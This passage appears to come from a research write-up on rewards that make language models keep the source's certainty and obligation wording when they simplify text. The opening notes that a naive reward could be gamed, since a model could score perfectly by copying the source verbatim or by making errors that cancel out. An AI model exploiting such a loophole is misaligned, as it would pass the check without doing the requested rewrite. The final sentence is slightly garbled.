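Averaging the changes first would let an added hedge cancel out a deleted one, so a model whose errors balanced out could score perfectly. Copying the source word for word would also score perfectly, so training would also have to reward the simplification or rephrasing the user requested.

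For answers that models write themselves, *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) fine-tunes models on answers with added hedges that leave the asserted content unchanged, so that the wording reflects the model's own uncertainty. This is the wrong goal for a rewrite, which should keep the certainty of the original text. A model might delete a radiologist's "possibly" because it is sure about the diagnosis, or hedge a plain finding because it is unsure.

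The method in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) is easier to adapt. It gives a model a response and a list of hedges that match a target level of confidence, then asks it to adjust the tone without changing the meaning. Several language models estimate a distribution of how confident each hedge sounds. Someone could use the method to repair a rewrite that changed the certainty of the source sentence, by setting the target to the source's level, but this use is untested.

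None of these methods covers obligations. A reward based only on certainty would not penalize a model for changing "must" to "should", so training would also need a separate penalty for changed obligations and a judge whose assessments of rules people had checked.
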